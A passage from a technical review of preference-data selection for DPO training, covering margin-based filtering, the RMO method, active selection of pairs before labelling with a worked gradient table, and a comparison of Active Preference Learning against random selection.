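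Selection also helped when the model generated new pairs in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the final score from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruction-tuned Llama and from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base version. The generated pairs were already those with the widest gap in one reward model's scores, but many were ambiguous under a second reward model.

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) change the training procedure as well as the data. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, filters out ambiguous and noisy pairs according to how their margins develop, fills each batch with pairs whose margins vary widely, and adds a loss term that encourages larger margins. They report higher win rates than DPO and SimPO on several models and datasets. Tracking margins over time is a promising way to separate hard but correctly labelled pairs from mislabelled ones, which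 can look the same in a single measurement. The margin of a hard but correctly labelled pair should eventually rise as the model learns from similar pairs. The added loss term is riskier, because DPO already puts no upper limit on the margin of a singly labelled pair, and the term encourages a still larger margin on any mislabelled pair that the filter misses.

### Choosing pairs before they have labels

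All these methods select from labelled pairs. In active learning, a developer chooses the pairs first and pays for labels afterwards. Before labelling, the developer can compute the size of the implicit margin but not its sign, which depends on which response the annotator will prefer.

Qi and colleagues' gradient argument works better here, especially if the model being trained also selects the pairs. Suppose the model prefers one response by a margin of $m$, and the label matches that preference with probability $a$. The average weight on the pair's gradient is $a\,\sigma(-m)+(1-a)\,\sigma(m)$. Matching and non-matching labels push the margin in opposite directions, and the average push is $a-\sigma(m)$. The table compares a calibrated model, for which $a=\sigma(m)$, with an overconfident one whose preferences match only 60% of labels at any margin above zero.

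| Size of margin | Average weight, calibrated model | Average weight, overconfident model | Average push, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

Pairs with a margin near zero always have the largest average weight, but only by a little when the model is overconfident. The average push, which corrects overconfidence, is strongest at large margins for such a model and zero at every margin for a calibrated one. There is therefore a case for choosing either small or large margins, and researchers have tried both. Yang and colleagues choose pairs with small implicit margins for labelling, and Huang and colleagues cite this as an improvement over other choices. Active Preference Learning (APL), another method from 2024, picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain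 and then the pairs with the largest margins.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared APL with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses as it trains. The experiment used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, data on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. APL had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that newly generated responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. Because APL selects the pairs with the largest margins, the experiment doesn't show whether selecting those with the smallest would have done better.

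With the weakest judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting version, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 10 points. A selection method with a high win rate could therefore still be making the model worse.

On the benchmarks, APL clearly helped in only one case, when Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness. Training with random pairs lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, mostly because a few runs collapsed. With APL, accuracy hardly changed. The stronger models rarely collapsed under either method, so they had little to gain from APL.
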